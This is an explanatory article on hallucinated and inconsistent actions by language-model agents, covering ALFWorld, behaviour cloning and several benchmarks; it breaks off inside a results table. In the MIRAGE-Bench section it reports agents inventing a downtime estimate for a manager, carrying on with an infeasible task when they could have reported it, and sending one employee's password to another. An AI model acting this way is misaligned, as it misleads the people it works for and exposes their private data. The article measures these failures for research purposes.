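# Hallucinated and inconsistent actions in language-model agents, and how training on demonstrations reduces them

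## Language models as agents, and what it means to clone demonstrations

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions to take in an environment, such as a game, a website, a database or a simulated house. The model receives a text description of the situation and replies in text. Software turns the reply into a command, and the environment executes it and returns a new description. This cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent reaches a step limit.

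Language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, which doesn't require them to act in an environment. Agents built directly on them often issue commands that the environment cannot execute, try to use objects that are not there, or act differently when the same situation recurs. A common remedy is to train the model first on recordings of the task done well, called demonstrations, and then on its own attempts. Training a model to reproduce the actions in demonstrations is called behaviour cloning.

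### One step in a text household

Much of the research on this subject uses ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a simulated household. It pairs a 3D simulator with a text version of the same rooms, and work on language models mostly uses the text version. It has six types of task: put an object somewhere, examine it under a lamp, clean it and put it away, heat it and put it away, cool it and put it away, or put away two objects of the same kind. The benchmark has 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in rooms that also occur in training, and 134 in new rooms.

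The text engine stores the state of a room as a set of facts. In one of Shridhar and colleagues' examples, the player is at the microwave, the microwave is closed, it can be opened, and it contains a mug. Each command is a rule with conditions, and opening the microwave replaces "closed" with "open" in the set of facts. If a command's conditions do not hold, nothing changes and the environment returns "Nothing happens". An admissible action is one that the environment can execute in its current state, so the set of admissible actions changes from step to step.

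*Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure* (Kruengkrai and Yoshino, 2025) includes the full transcript of a short run in which the agent must put a book on a sofa. The agent goes to the sofa and finds a laptop and a pillow. It then goes to the side table, finds three books, and takes book 3. Next it issues "close sidetable 1", which does nothing because a side table can't be closed. The agent returns to the sofa and puts the book down, which completes the task.

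Take the command that picked up the book. A current system would produce it in four moves.

1. Software assembles a prompt. The template in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is typical: it contains the task, the number of steps taken so far, the most recent observations and commands, the current observation and a list of the admissible actions. With this template the model has no other record of the run, so whatever has dropped out of the recent history is gone.
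2. The model writes tokens, the words and word fragments that language models work in. The instructions call for some step-by-step reasoning and then one command between a pair of tags.
3. A parser, an ordinary piece of code, extracts the text between the tags and checks it.
4. The environment executes the command and returns the next observation, here that the agent has picked up book 3.

Set-ups differ in how they respond to a bad command. The original response, "Nothing happens", doesn't indicate what went wrong, and Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent which always picks its most probable command tends to get stuck at this point, repeating the same mistake. In the version that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used in *PEARL*, if the agent's output has no tagged command, or has one outside the admissible list, the environment returns "Invalid action" and shows the list again.

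Including the list in the prompt greatly affects the results. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, ran the same 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with and without it. Without the list, the prompt gave only the general forms of the commands, such as "go to (receptacle)". In that condition, 98.38% of steps ended with no action executed, and the model finished 0.02% of single attempts. With the list, those figures were 63.28% and 11.48%. A failure rate therefore depends on the prompt and parser as well as the model, so two papers that report results for the same model on the same benchmark may have measured rather different things.

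Even with a perfect list of admissible actions, an agent still has most of the task left to solve. In an opening prompt reproduced in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), the task is to find two knives and put them in a drawer. The prompt lists more than thirty admissible actions, nearly all of the form "go to cabinet 7". The agent can execute any of them, but few lead to a knife.

### State, observation, action and policy

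The state is the full condition of the environment, including what is inside the closed drawers. The observation is the part of the state that the environment describes to the agent after each command. Kruengkrai and Yoshino therefore treat the household as a partially observed Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. In this model, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent never sees the state directly.

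A single observation is rarely enough to act on. An agent looking for a knife, for example, may need to remember that it saw one in a drawer it opened six steps ago. The agent works from a history of the task, the observations and its own actions so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$. In *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, Qiao, He and colleagues (2026) loosely call this whole history the state, which is convenient for their proofs, but it is not the same as the state of the room the agent is in.

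An action is one complete command. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation, and in a language-model agent the model is the policy. A reward is a number that scores what happened. In most ALFWorld experiments, the agent receives a reward only at the end of the task, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the current policy. Many papers use "trajectory" or "episode" to mean much the same thing.

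The model does not choose a command in one piece. It writes one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, so the probability of an action $a_t$ made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(w_i \mid h_t, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Because the token probabilities are multiplied, small chances of error compound over a command. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at each of ten positions, the whole command comes out right about 90% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it comes out right only about 35% of the time. A single wrong token can also make an otherwise correct command wrong. Kruengkrai and Yoshino's agent sometimes wrote "go to sofa 2" in a room with one sofa, a command that is as good English as "go to sofa 1" and differs from it only in the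 last token.

When a model reasons before giving a command, the command is conditioned on the reasoning tokens as well as the history. The probability of a command given the history alone is therefore an average over all the reasoning the model might have written first. The command also depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws from the distribution, so two sampled runs from an identical prompt can differ from the first step.

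### Pretraining, cloning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining comes first and uses very large amounts of text. For a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens, the model's parameters move so as to reduce

$$-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

the objective as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives it. The loss is low when the model assigned high probability to the token that actually came next. A good deal of household knowledge comes along with this, for instance that knives tend to be in kitchens. Che and colleagues point out what is missing: next-token pretraining contains no direct supervision of how a situation changes after an action. The models that people deploy as agents have usually had further training in following instructions, so "a model trained only to predict text" is already a simplification.

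Behaviour cloning starts from that model and a set of demonstrations. In ALFWorld the demonstrator is usually a hand-written program. It splits "heat a mug and put it on the coffee table" into subgoals (find the mug, pick it up, find the microwave, and so on) and carries them out in order. In Kruengkrai and Yoshino's notation, lightly simplified, the loss on a demonstration of $T$ steps is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid h_t^*),$$

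where $a_t^*$ is the demonstrator's action and $h_t^*$ the history that led up to it. The observations serve only as context. No reward appears anywhere, so everything the training conveys about good and bad actions comes from the choice of demonstrations.

The pretraining and cloning losses are alike because pretraining can itself be seen as cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats next-token pretraining as behaviour cloning in which each token is an action and the writers of the text are the demonstrators. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) does the same and traces cloning back to work by Pomerleau in 1988. In the cloning stage, the model still learns to predict text, but now the text comes from demonstrations of the task. After cloning, the likely continuation of a household observation is a short command that a competent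 demonstrator issued in that position, where before it might have been a paragraph of advice.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own attempts at tasks instead of from demonstrations. The environment or a checking program scores each run, and the update makes the actions in high-scoring runs more probable. The designer chooses the scoring rule. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* gives 10 for success and subtracts 0.1 for each invalid action, whereas Yang and colleagues reward only success and turn that penalty off. Kruengkrai and Yoshino show that if the only reward is a 1 at the end and the agent trains only on its successes, the objective becomes the cloning loss applied to the agent's own runs. Every action in a successful run then gets the same weight, including the attempt to close the side table.

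The method's main weakness is that it depends on the model sometimes succeeding. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts a task several times, and the update depends on how the scores of those attempts differ. Qiao and colleagues note that if rewards record only success or failure and every attempt fails, the scores are identical and the task reward provides no signal for learning.

### What "supervised pre-training" means here

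In discussions of agents, "supervised pre-training" means the cloning stage that comes after the language model's own pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The subtitle of *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses "pretraining" in this sense, for cloned policies that will later be fine-tuned. Other papers call the same stage supervised fine-tuning, because it follows the language model's pretraining, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* calls it "SFT warmup".

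"Base" also has two meanings. The base agent is the model after cloning and before reinforcement learning, while the "base model" in the results of Yang and colleagues and of Che and colleagues is the model before any agent training. A gain "over base" may therefore include the effect of demonstrations or not.

### The claim, taken apart

In *Divide and Conquer*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for cloning demonstrations before further training when they explain one stage of their training method, GLIDER. They write that a language model deployed directly may produce "hallucinatory or inconsistent actions" because of a semantic discrepancy between natural language, which it learned by next-token prediction, and the environment it has to act in. They therefore clone demonstrations to build a base agent, aiming to make later learning more stable and more sample-efficient,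 with fewer attempts or examples needed for a given gain. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about efficiency for environments with specialised commands and observations.

This combines three claims: that the semantic gap produces the bad actions, that cloning reduces them, and that reinforcement learning works better when it starts from a model trained by cloning. Any of these could be true without the others, and they need different experiments.

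The failures could instead come from a prompt that leaves out the available commands, a strict parser, a small model, or noisy sampling. In Che and colleagues' runs, supplying the list of admissible actions removed a good share of the failures without any training, so at least some of them came from missing information about the interface. An improvement after training doesn't settle the cause either. In another arm of the same study, Che and colleagues trained the model to predict the next observation but set the reward by coin flip, so the reward held no information about the household. Failed steps still fell from 63.28% to 19.50% with the list in the prompt, so something in that training other than rewards for correct predictions helped.

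A test of whether cloning reduces bad actions has to count them before and after cloning, using the same tasks, prompt and decoding. Success rates are a poor substitute because a run can succeed despite an inadmissible command, as the run with the book did, and an agent can fail without issuing one, for example by wandering from cabinet to cabinet until time runs out. In their ablations, Hu and colleagues removed training stages one at a time, but they reported task scores rather than counts of bad actions.

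A fair test of how much cloning helps later reinforcement learning would compare training with and without the cloning stage, and include the cost of the demonstrations. The benefit probably depends on how capable the model is at the start. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a small network that had to generate commands token by token. They put the chance of randomly generating a valid ten-token command at $7.02 \times 10^{-44}$, and the agent made no meaningful progress. In 2026, Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model already solved 35.6% of ALFWorld tasks before this training, and 94.6% after 300 updates of ordinary GRPO.

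## How to recognise and measure hallucinated, invalid and inconsistent actions

Some agent failures are easier to count than others. A program can count the commands that an environment rejects. A person or another model has to compare an executed command with the prompt to tell whether the agent misread something. Inconsistency between runs shows up only when the logs of several runs are compared.

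### Sorting a logged step

For each step, the log should include the full prompt, the model's raw output including any reasoning, the command the parser extracted, the actions admissible at that moment, and the environment's response. Four checks then classify the step.

1. Did the parser find a command? If not, the output is unparseable.
2. Was the command admissible? If not, it joins the unparseable outputs in the count of invalid actions.
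3. Did the command, or the reasoning behind it, rely on something that the prompt contradicts or gives no grounds for? If so, the action is hallucinated.
4. If the command was admissible and its basis was sound, did it help? If not, it is a faithful but wrong choice.

The third check applies to rejected commands as well as executed ones. In a room with one sofa, "Go to sofa 2" is inadmissible because the agent has invented a sofa. "Close sidetable 1" is also inadmissible, but the side table exists, and an agent without a list of admissible commands may have no way of knowing that it can't be closed. If the prompt lists the admissible commands, "Close sidetable 1" contradicts the prompt, so its label changes.

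*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a wrong action as anything incorrect or suboptimal, and a hallucinated action as one that results from fabricated or misperceived information in the agent's context. It lists several causes of error that are not hallucination: unfamiliarity with the software, poor planning, and a context window too short to hold the relevant history. To identify the last of these, the log needs the full prompt for every step. An agent that reopens a drawer it searched twenty steps ago has ignored its history only if that history was still in the prompt.

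The third check is the hardest to apply consistently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose settling three things beforehand: a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output is hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. A claim can also be judged "unknown", which doesn't count as hallucination.

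In a text-based household simulation, the engine stores the facts about the world, so a program can check many of an agent's claims automatically. But the program should not count a reasonable guess as a hallucination just because it conflicts with facts the agent hasn't seen. For example, an agent can reasonably open a drawer to look for a knife, even if the drawer turns out to be empty. It has hallucinated if it opens the drawer because it "saw a knife there earlier" when it saw none.

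### A tally of 200 steps

Take an invented log in which an agent attempts five household tasks four times each, with ten steps per attempt.

| Result of the step | Example | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable | A paragraph of advice with no command | 6 |
| Inadmissible, context read correctly | Closing a side table | 12 |
| Inadmissible, context invented or misread | Going to a second sofa that doesn't exist | 18 |
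| Executed, context invented or misread | Serving a mug as "heated" after the heating command failed | 14 |
| Executed, faithful but wrong | Looking for a knife in the bathroom | 40 |
| Executed, faithful and useful | Picking up the book | 110 |

The invalid-action rate is 36 out of 200 steps, or 18%, and the hallucination rate is 32 out of 200, or 16%. The share of steps with at least one fault is 50 out of 200, or 25%. Adding the two rates would give 34% because it counts the 18 steps with both faults twice.

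A filter that blocked every invalid action would still let through the 14 hallucinated steps that the environment executed. These steps are 7% of all steps but 8.5% of executed ones, so anyone reporting this rate needs to state the denominator.

Steps within a run also depend on each other. An agent that sends "go to sofa 2" eight times adds eight bad actions to the count, though it made one mistake and failed to recover from it. The number of runs with at least one bad action is therefore also useful, as is how often the agent issues a valid command after a rejection.

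### Rejected commands in 2023 and 2026

In *AgentBench*, an early large count of such failures, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran 27 models in eight environments and recorded why each run ended. A run ended when the model finished normally, gave output in the wrong format, took an invalid action, ran out of turns or ran out of context. A run that finished normally could still have failed the task.

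The results depended heavily on the environment. In ALFWorld, 64.1% of runs ended with an invalid action and none with a format error. In the database tasks, 53.3% ended with a format error and none with an invalid action, which the researchers attributed partly to a strict format check that allowed no second attempt. In a puzzle game where the agent asks yes-or-no questions, 82.5% ran out of turns. These classes describe only how a run ended, so they miss any hallucinated action that the environment accepted earlier in the run.

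By 2026 the strongest models rarely lost a game through invalid commands, but some others still did. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduces XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess endgames. In every position the model can force checkmate, and a strong chess engine defends. Twelve models, none newer than spring 2026, played each position three times in each of two settings. In the full-view setting, the model received the board and a list of legal moves after every move. In the restricted setting, it saw the board once and then had to track the position from the moves. A model forfeited the game if it had too many actions rejected in one turn or gave too many replies without a command.

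| Model | Forfeits, full view (%) | Forfeits, restricted (%) | Wins, full view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2 | 0.3 | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 25.5 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 13.2 | 2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.0 | 25.2 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0 | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.1 | 93.8 | 0.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.8 | 93.8 | 0.8 |
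| DeepSeek R1 | 2.2 | 25.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8 | 31.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 0.3 |

A low forfeit rate is weak evidence that a model plays well. With the full view, DeepSeek V3.2 never forfeited but won only 0.3% of its games. In most full-view games, the agent made only legal moves until it was checkmated or had no legal moves left. Even when a model opened with the engine's preferred first move, it won only 13.9% of the time.

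The forfeit rate also combines how often a model makes illegal moves with whether it can recover from them. In the restricted setting, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5% of their rejected actions. The four models with the most wins in the full-view setting recovered from at least 88% of theirs in both settings.

The prompt behind the restricted results wrongly described the standard opening position of Chinese chess, while the first message showed the actual endgame. Of the 3,304 moves rejected on the first turn, 70.5% were legal only from the standard opening. Many of these models were evidently playing from the wrong board, so the results are not clear evidence of poor memory for the position.

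Chai and colleagues later reran the two strongest models with a corrected prompt, on positions that each had already won. Without board updates or query commands, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 41.7% of games and GPT-5.5 won 38.1%, compared with 20.0% and 9.5% on the same positions in the original restricted setting. For these two models, much of the drop therefore came from the prompt and feedback rather than from the missing board. Neither model had forfeited often, so the rerun doesn't show how much of the 93.8% a better prompt would remove.

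### MIRAGE-Bench and its frozen decisions

The moves from the wrong board were easy to catch because the rules made them illegal. *MIRAGE-Bench* is aimed at hallucinated actions in general, including the ones an environment executes without complaint. Zhang and colleagues sort them by what the action is unfaithful to:

- The task instructions, as when an agent acts on a wish that the user never expressed.
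- The interaction history, as when it repeats a step that it has already completed.
- The current observation, as when it clicks a button that isn't on the page.

Such failures are hard to study in live runs, because two runs of the same task soon diverge and the situation being studied may never recur. The researchers therefore ran agents in six existing environments, covering websites, office software, a desktop computer, customer service and programming. They read the runs by hand and discarded failures with other causes, such as getting lost in a menu. They kept the steps where the agent's input contained both the hazard and enough evidence for a correct decision, and saved the complete input at each step as a "snapshot". To test a model, they gave it a snapshot and asked for the next action. They made further snapshots by having another model, o4-mini, edit the saved ones, for example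 by swapping in a different question from a colleague.

The snapshots cover six risk settings, one of which has two variants. The ranges below exclude the two DeepSeek models, whose context windows were too small for some snapshots.

| Risk setting | What the agent faces | Hallucinated actions, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope query | A colleague asks something the agent has no information about | 32–50 |
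| Unexpected transition | The last command did not have its intended effect | 21–56 |
| Unachievable goal | The task requires something that doesn't exist | 41–65 |
| Ill-specified instructions | The instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or misleading | 20–49 |
| Flawed history, repetitive | The agent has been repeating itself | 23–59 |
| Flawed history, erroneous | Earlier steps produced explicit errors | 19–40 |
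| Pop-up distraction | An advertisement, survey or notification appears | 0–15 |

One of the unachievable goals was to sort a list of incidents by a column called "Company eye", which did not exist. The agent, running on GPT-4o, had a command for reporting infeasible tasks, but it selected the "Company" column and carried on. In an out-of-scope case, an agent had to ask a manager to approve taking some code repositories offline. When she asked how long they would be down, the agent replied "1-2 weeks", a figure that appeared nowhere in its context.

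o4-mini also acts as the judge. It receives the tested model's reasoning and action, together with a scoring guide written for that risk setting, and gives 2 for a faithful action, 1 for an incomplete one and 0 for a hallucination. "Incomplete" covers behaviour such as searching further for a missing field without either inventing it or reporting the problem. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that score 0.

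Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate among the fully tested models, at 29.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed at 30.8%, then Qwen2.5-32B at 32.4%, Qwen2.5-72B at 33.4%, GPT-4o at 33.9%, Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36.9%, GPT-4o mini at 38.1% and Qwen2.5-7B at 41.6%. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rates, at 43.3% and 44.2%. These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the method.

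I wouldn't read much into differences of a few points, because the judge's scores matched human labels for 75.6% of a sample of 160 actions, and for 78.9% of the hallucinated actions alone.

The rates also don't estimate how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose hazardous snapshots. The label is somewhat broader than its definition, too. In the unexpected-transition setting, Zhang and colleagues class an agent that gives up too early as hallucinating, although they concede that it doesn't imagine success. Under the sorting procedure above, giving up too early would be a faithful but wrong choice.

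### The password sent to the wrong person

The clearest case in *MIRAGE-Bench* is set in a simulated software company, where an agent has to tell several employees that their passwords are invalid and ask them for new ones. It has just messaged Mike Chen and now needs to open a conversation with Mark Johnson.

To switch to the conversation with Mark, the agent should click a button and then type his name. Instead, it puts his name inside the click command, which doesn't work, and the screen still shows the conversation with Mike. The agent then acts as if the switch had succeeded and sends the message meant for Mark, with his password details, to Mike.

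The first of these two steps was a badly formed command, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to limited knowledge of web interfaces. The second was admissible, since sending a message to an open conversation is normal, so a filter for invalid commands would not have caught it. But it was inconsistent with the observation, which showed whose conversation was open.

This mistake can cause another. If Mike replies with a new password, the agent may take it for Mark's and set it for both accounts.

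To build more tests of this kind, the researchers found steps in recorded runs where an agent switched conversations. They then replaced the observation after the switch with the one before it. The command seems to have had no effect, so a faithful agent should notice and try again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hallucinated in 20.5% of these unexpected-transition snapshots, and both Llama models in 56.4%.

### Locating the step where the trouble began

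*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the step responsible for a failure as the earliest one whose correction would turn a wrong final result into a right one. In the password leak, that step was the malformed click, because a correct click would have opened Mark's conversation. The hallucination came one step later. A log should therefore mark the first error and the hallucinated action separately, because training the agent to click properly and training it to check the screen are different fixes.

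The benchmark has 693 runs from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps each, and 443 of the runs contain a hallucination. Its definition of hallucination is broader than that of *MIRAGE-Bench* and includes mathematical mistakes and failures to call a necessary tool, if the run ends in a plausible but wrong answer. The benchmark also excludes runs on which four language models fully agreed, which makes the remaining set harder than an ordinary log.

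When models read a whole run at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the responsible step 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. It located 64.4% of reasoning errors but only 14.6% of tool-use errors, the category closest to bad commands in household or website tasks. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on tool-use errors. Longer runs were also harder. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

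Feeding the run to GPT-5 one step at a time and stopping at the first suspected hallucination raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. Human annotators also found the task difficult. Their initial agreement on the responsible step was 77.9%, and they resolved their disagreements by discussion.

A model's opinion about where an agent went wrong in a real log is a starting point for investigation. The environment's record is better evidence where it exists. In a text-based household simulation, for example, you can use it to establish whether the agent ever heated a mug.

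### Consistency over repeated runs

To measure consistency, someone has to run each task several times from the same starting state. A common measure is the chance that all of $k$ runs succeed, written pass^k. If task $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of success on each run, runs are independent and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k.$$

Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

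Two agents with the same average success rate can have quite different pass^4 scores. Suppose both succeed 80% of the time. If the first has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 is $0.8^4$, or 41%. If the second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half, its pass^4 is $(1 + 0.6^4)/2$, or 56%. The second agent is easier to work with, because a user can learn which tasks to trust it with.

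In practice nobody knows $p_i$. With $c_i$ successes in $n$ runs of a task, the standard estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the fraction of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. In the invented log, say the five tasks succeeded 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 times out of four. Average success is 60%. For $k=2$ the task values are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so pass^2 is 50%. For $k=4$ only the first two tasks count, and pass^4 is 40%. On the same log, pass@4 is 80%.

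Recent agents show gaps of this size and larger. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Over ten runs, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% every time. In a test with three runs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a 70.2% success rate and solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs. Kimi 2.5 averaged 50.8% and solved 35.7% in all three. On XiangqiBench with the full view, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 46 of the 119 positions at least once but only seven all three times.

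Random sampling of tokens explains only part of the variation between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned it off for three smaller models. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others.

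Unclear instructions mattered too. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the scoring program would check, GPT-5's three-run figure rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some apparently erratic behaviour therefore comes from agents choosing between reasonable readings of a vague request when the scoring program accepts only one.

Averages can hide tasks that got worse, so the same study also compares settings task by task. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that become reliable, meaning that every run succeeds, and $c$ the number that stop being reliable. McNemar's test uses

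$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

to judge whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce. With the clearer instructions, GPT-5 gained 48 more reliable tasks than it lost. The same comparison would suit an agent before and after training on demonstrations.

The pass^k metric mixes consistency with ability, since an agent that always fails scores zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates them with a measure that scores each task $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, and averages over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. An agent that fails everything is therefore perfectly consistent, so the score is only useful alongside a success rate. The measure also overestimates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per task, as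 in the paper, a task with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

They tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service tasks and on general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. Outcome consistency was low throughout, even though they turned off sampling randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to changes and how well a model's confidence predicts success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

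Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions agents took across runs of the same task. The agents chose a similar mix of action types each time, but the order varied a good deal. Whether that matters depends on the task. An agent looking for a knife can search the cabinets in a different order each time without harm if it finds the knife, but a bank that has to audit its agent's refunds may want the same steps every time.

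## Why a model trained to predict text chooses actions badly

Even a low error rate per step can lead to a mistake in most long runs. If an agent makes a mistake on 3% of its steps and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a 30-step run without any is $0.97^{30}$, or about 40%. Cutting the error rate to 1% raises that chance to 74%, and reaching 90% requires an error rate of about 0.35%. An agent can recover from many mistakes, so these figures aren't success rates.

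The usual explanation for such faults is the semantic gap between text and action. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) describes this gap as a mismatch of units. Training optimises sequences of tokens, which are units of communication, while planning requires choosing between actions in the problem itself, such as moves on a grid. This does not explain how the gap produces a bad command. Researchers have proposed at least five mechanisms. The strength of the evidence for them varies widely, and demonstrations would correct some better than others.

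### Many wordings for one command

There are usually several natural ways to say the same thing, and a language model divides its probability among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which may both be right answers to a question but take probability away from each other. This is harmless in conversation but causes trouble when software accepts only one of the wordings.

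Suppose an agent is standing at a desk with a mug on it and should pick the mug up. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text the model might write | Probability | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| take mug 1 from desk 1 | 0.12 | Yes |
| pick up the mug | 0.25 | No |
| grab the mug from the desk | 0.15 | No |
| I'll take the mug now | 0.08 | No |
| go to desk 2 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Other text, none of it a command | 0.20 | No |

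The model gives 60% probability to picking up the mug and 20% to walking to the other desk, so it favors the right action. With greedy decoding, though, it writes "pick up the mug", which the environment rejects. With sampling, the environment rejects 68% of its outputs. If the software scores only the accepted commands and takes the more probable, it chooses "go to desk 2", at 0.20, over the accepted command for picking up the mug, at 0.12, and the agent walks away from the mug. This last failure is the hardest to notice because the invalid-action rate is zero.

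*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the probability lost to synonyms. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of accepted strings and $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ contains every string that means the same as $\ell$, the loss is

$$\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big(P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\big).$$

Here that is $0.60 - 0.12 = 0.48$. The same paper shows that such a loss can't change the model's choice among the accepted strings if the total probability outside them is smaller than the gap between the two most probable accepted strings. In the example, 0.68 lies outside and the gap is 0.08, so wording can decide the outcome. If the model had given 0.70 to the "take" command and 0.10 to "go to desk 2", the remaining 0.20 could not have overturned a lead of 0.60.

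Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, met this problem early in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions. They showed GPT-3 and Codex one example of a task with its plan, then asked for a plan for a new task such as "make breakfast". The larger models' plans were plausible, but executability was only 18%. Huang and colleagues give three reasons:

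- The sentence had the wrong form, as in "I first walk to the bedroom" where the simulator expected "walk to" and a place.
- The words had no counterpart in the simulator, as in "microwave the chocolate milk".
- The verb was ambiguous, as in "open TV" for "switch on TV".

Their remedy, which left the model's parameters unchanged, used a second language model to compare each proposed step with all the admissible actions and substitute the one closest in meaning. They added the substituted action to the prompt so that the planner would continue from an executable step. They also chose an example plan similar to the new task. Executability rose to 79%, but human judges rated the plans somewhat less correct than before, so making the steps executable did not ensure that the plans still did what they were meant to do.

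Wording can't explain every invalid action. In Che and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, most steps ended with no action executed, even though the prompt listed the exact admissible commands. A model may still fail to copy a command from the prompt, but it has seen the correct wording. VirtualHome plans could also fail because the agent tried to grab milk from a closed fridge, which rewording the action would not fix.

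### Conditions that the instruction leaves out

Suppose someone asks an agent to clear a workbench with a coffee mug, a 50 kg cable spool and a coffee stain on it. They don't mention that the spool is too heavy for one agent or that the stain needs a cloth. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 16,592 text-based tasks to test whether agents work out such conditions from the environment. In their simulator, picking up a cloth adds cleaning to the agent's possible actions, and putting the cloth down removes it.

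The paper's main result is that models succeed on 85–96% of tasks when the instruction fully specifies the action, and on 29–53% when feasibility depends on something the instruction leaves out. The second range matches only the hardest of the seven task types, so it is less general than it sounds. The table shows success rates in per cent for two large models, and for a small one before and after fine-tuning.

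| Task type | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Place cup 1 on table 1 | 95.3 | 96.6 | 0.6 | 76.3 |
| Explicit collaboration | A and B, open the heavy cabinet together | 92.5 | 90.0 | 8.5 | 22.5 |
| Tool use | Clean the table | 89.9 | 80.0 | 1.8 | 45.0 |
| Attribute reasoning | Move the heaviest cup | 55.7 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 33.5 |
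| Implicit collaboration | Move a table too heavy for one agent | 91.0 | 77.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Compound reasoning | Clean the heaviest table | 79.4 | 69.2 | 2.9 | 36.5 |
| Compound collaboration | Cooperatively repair the television | 53.0 | 32.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

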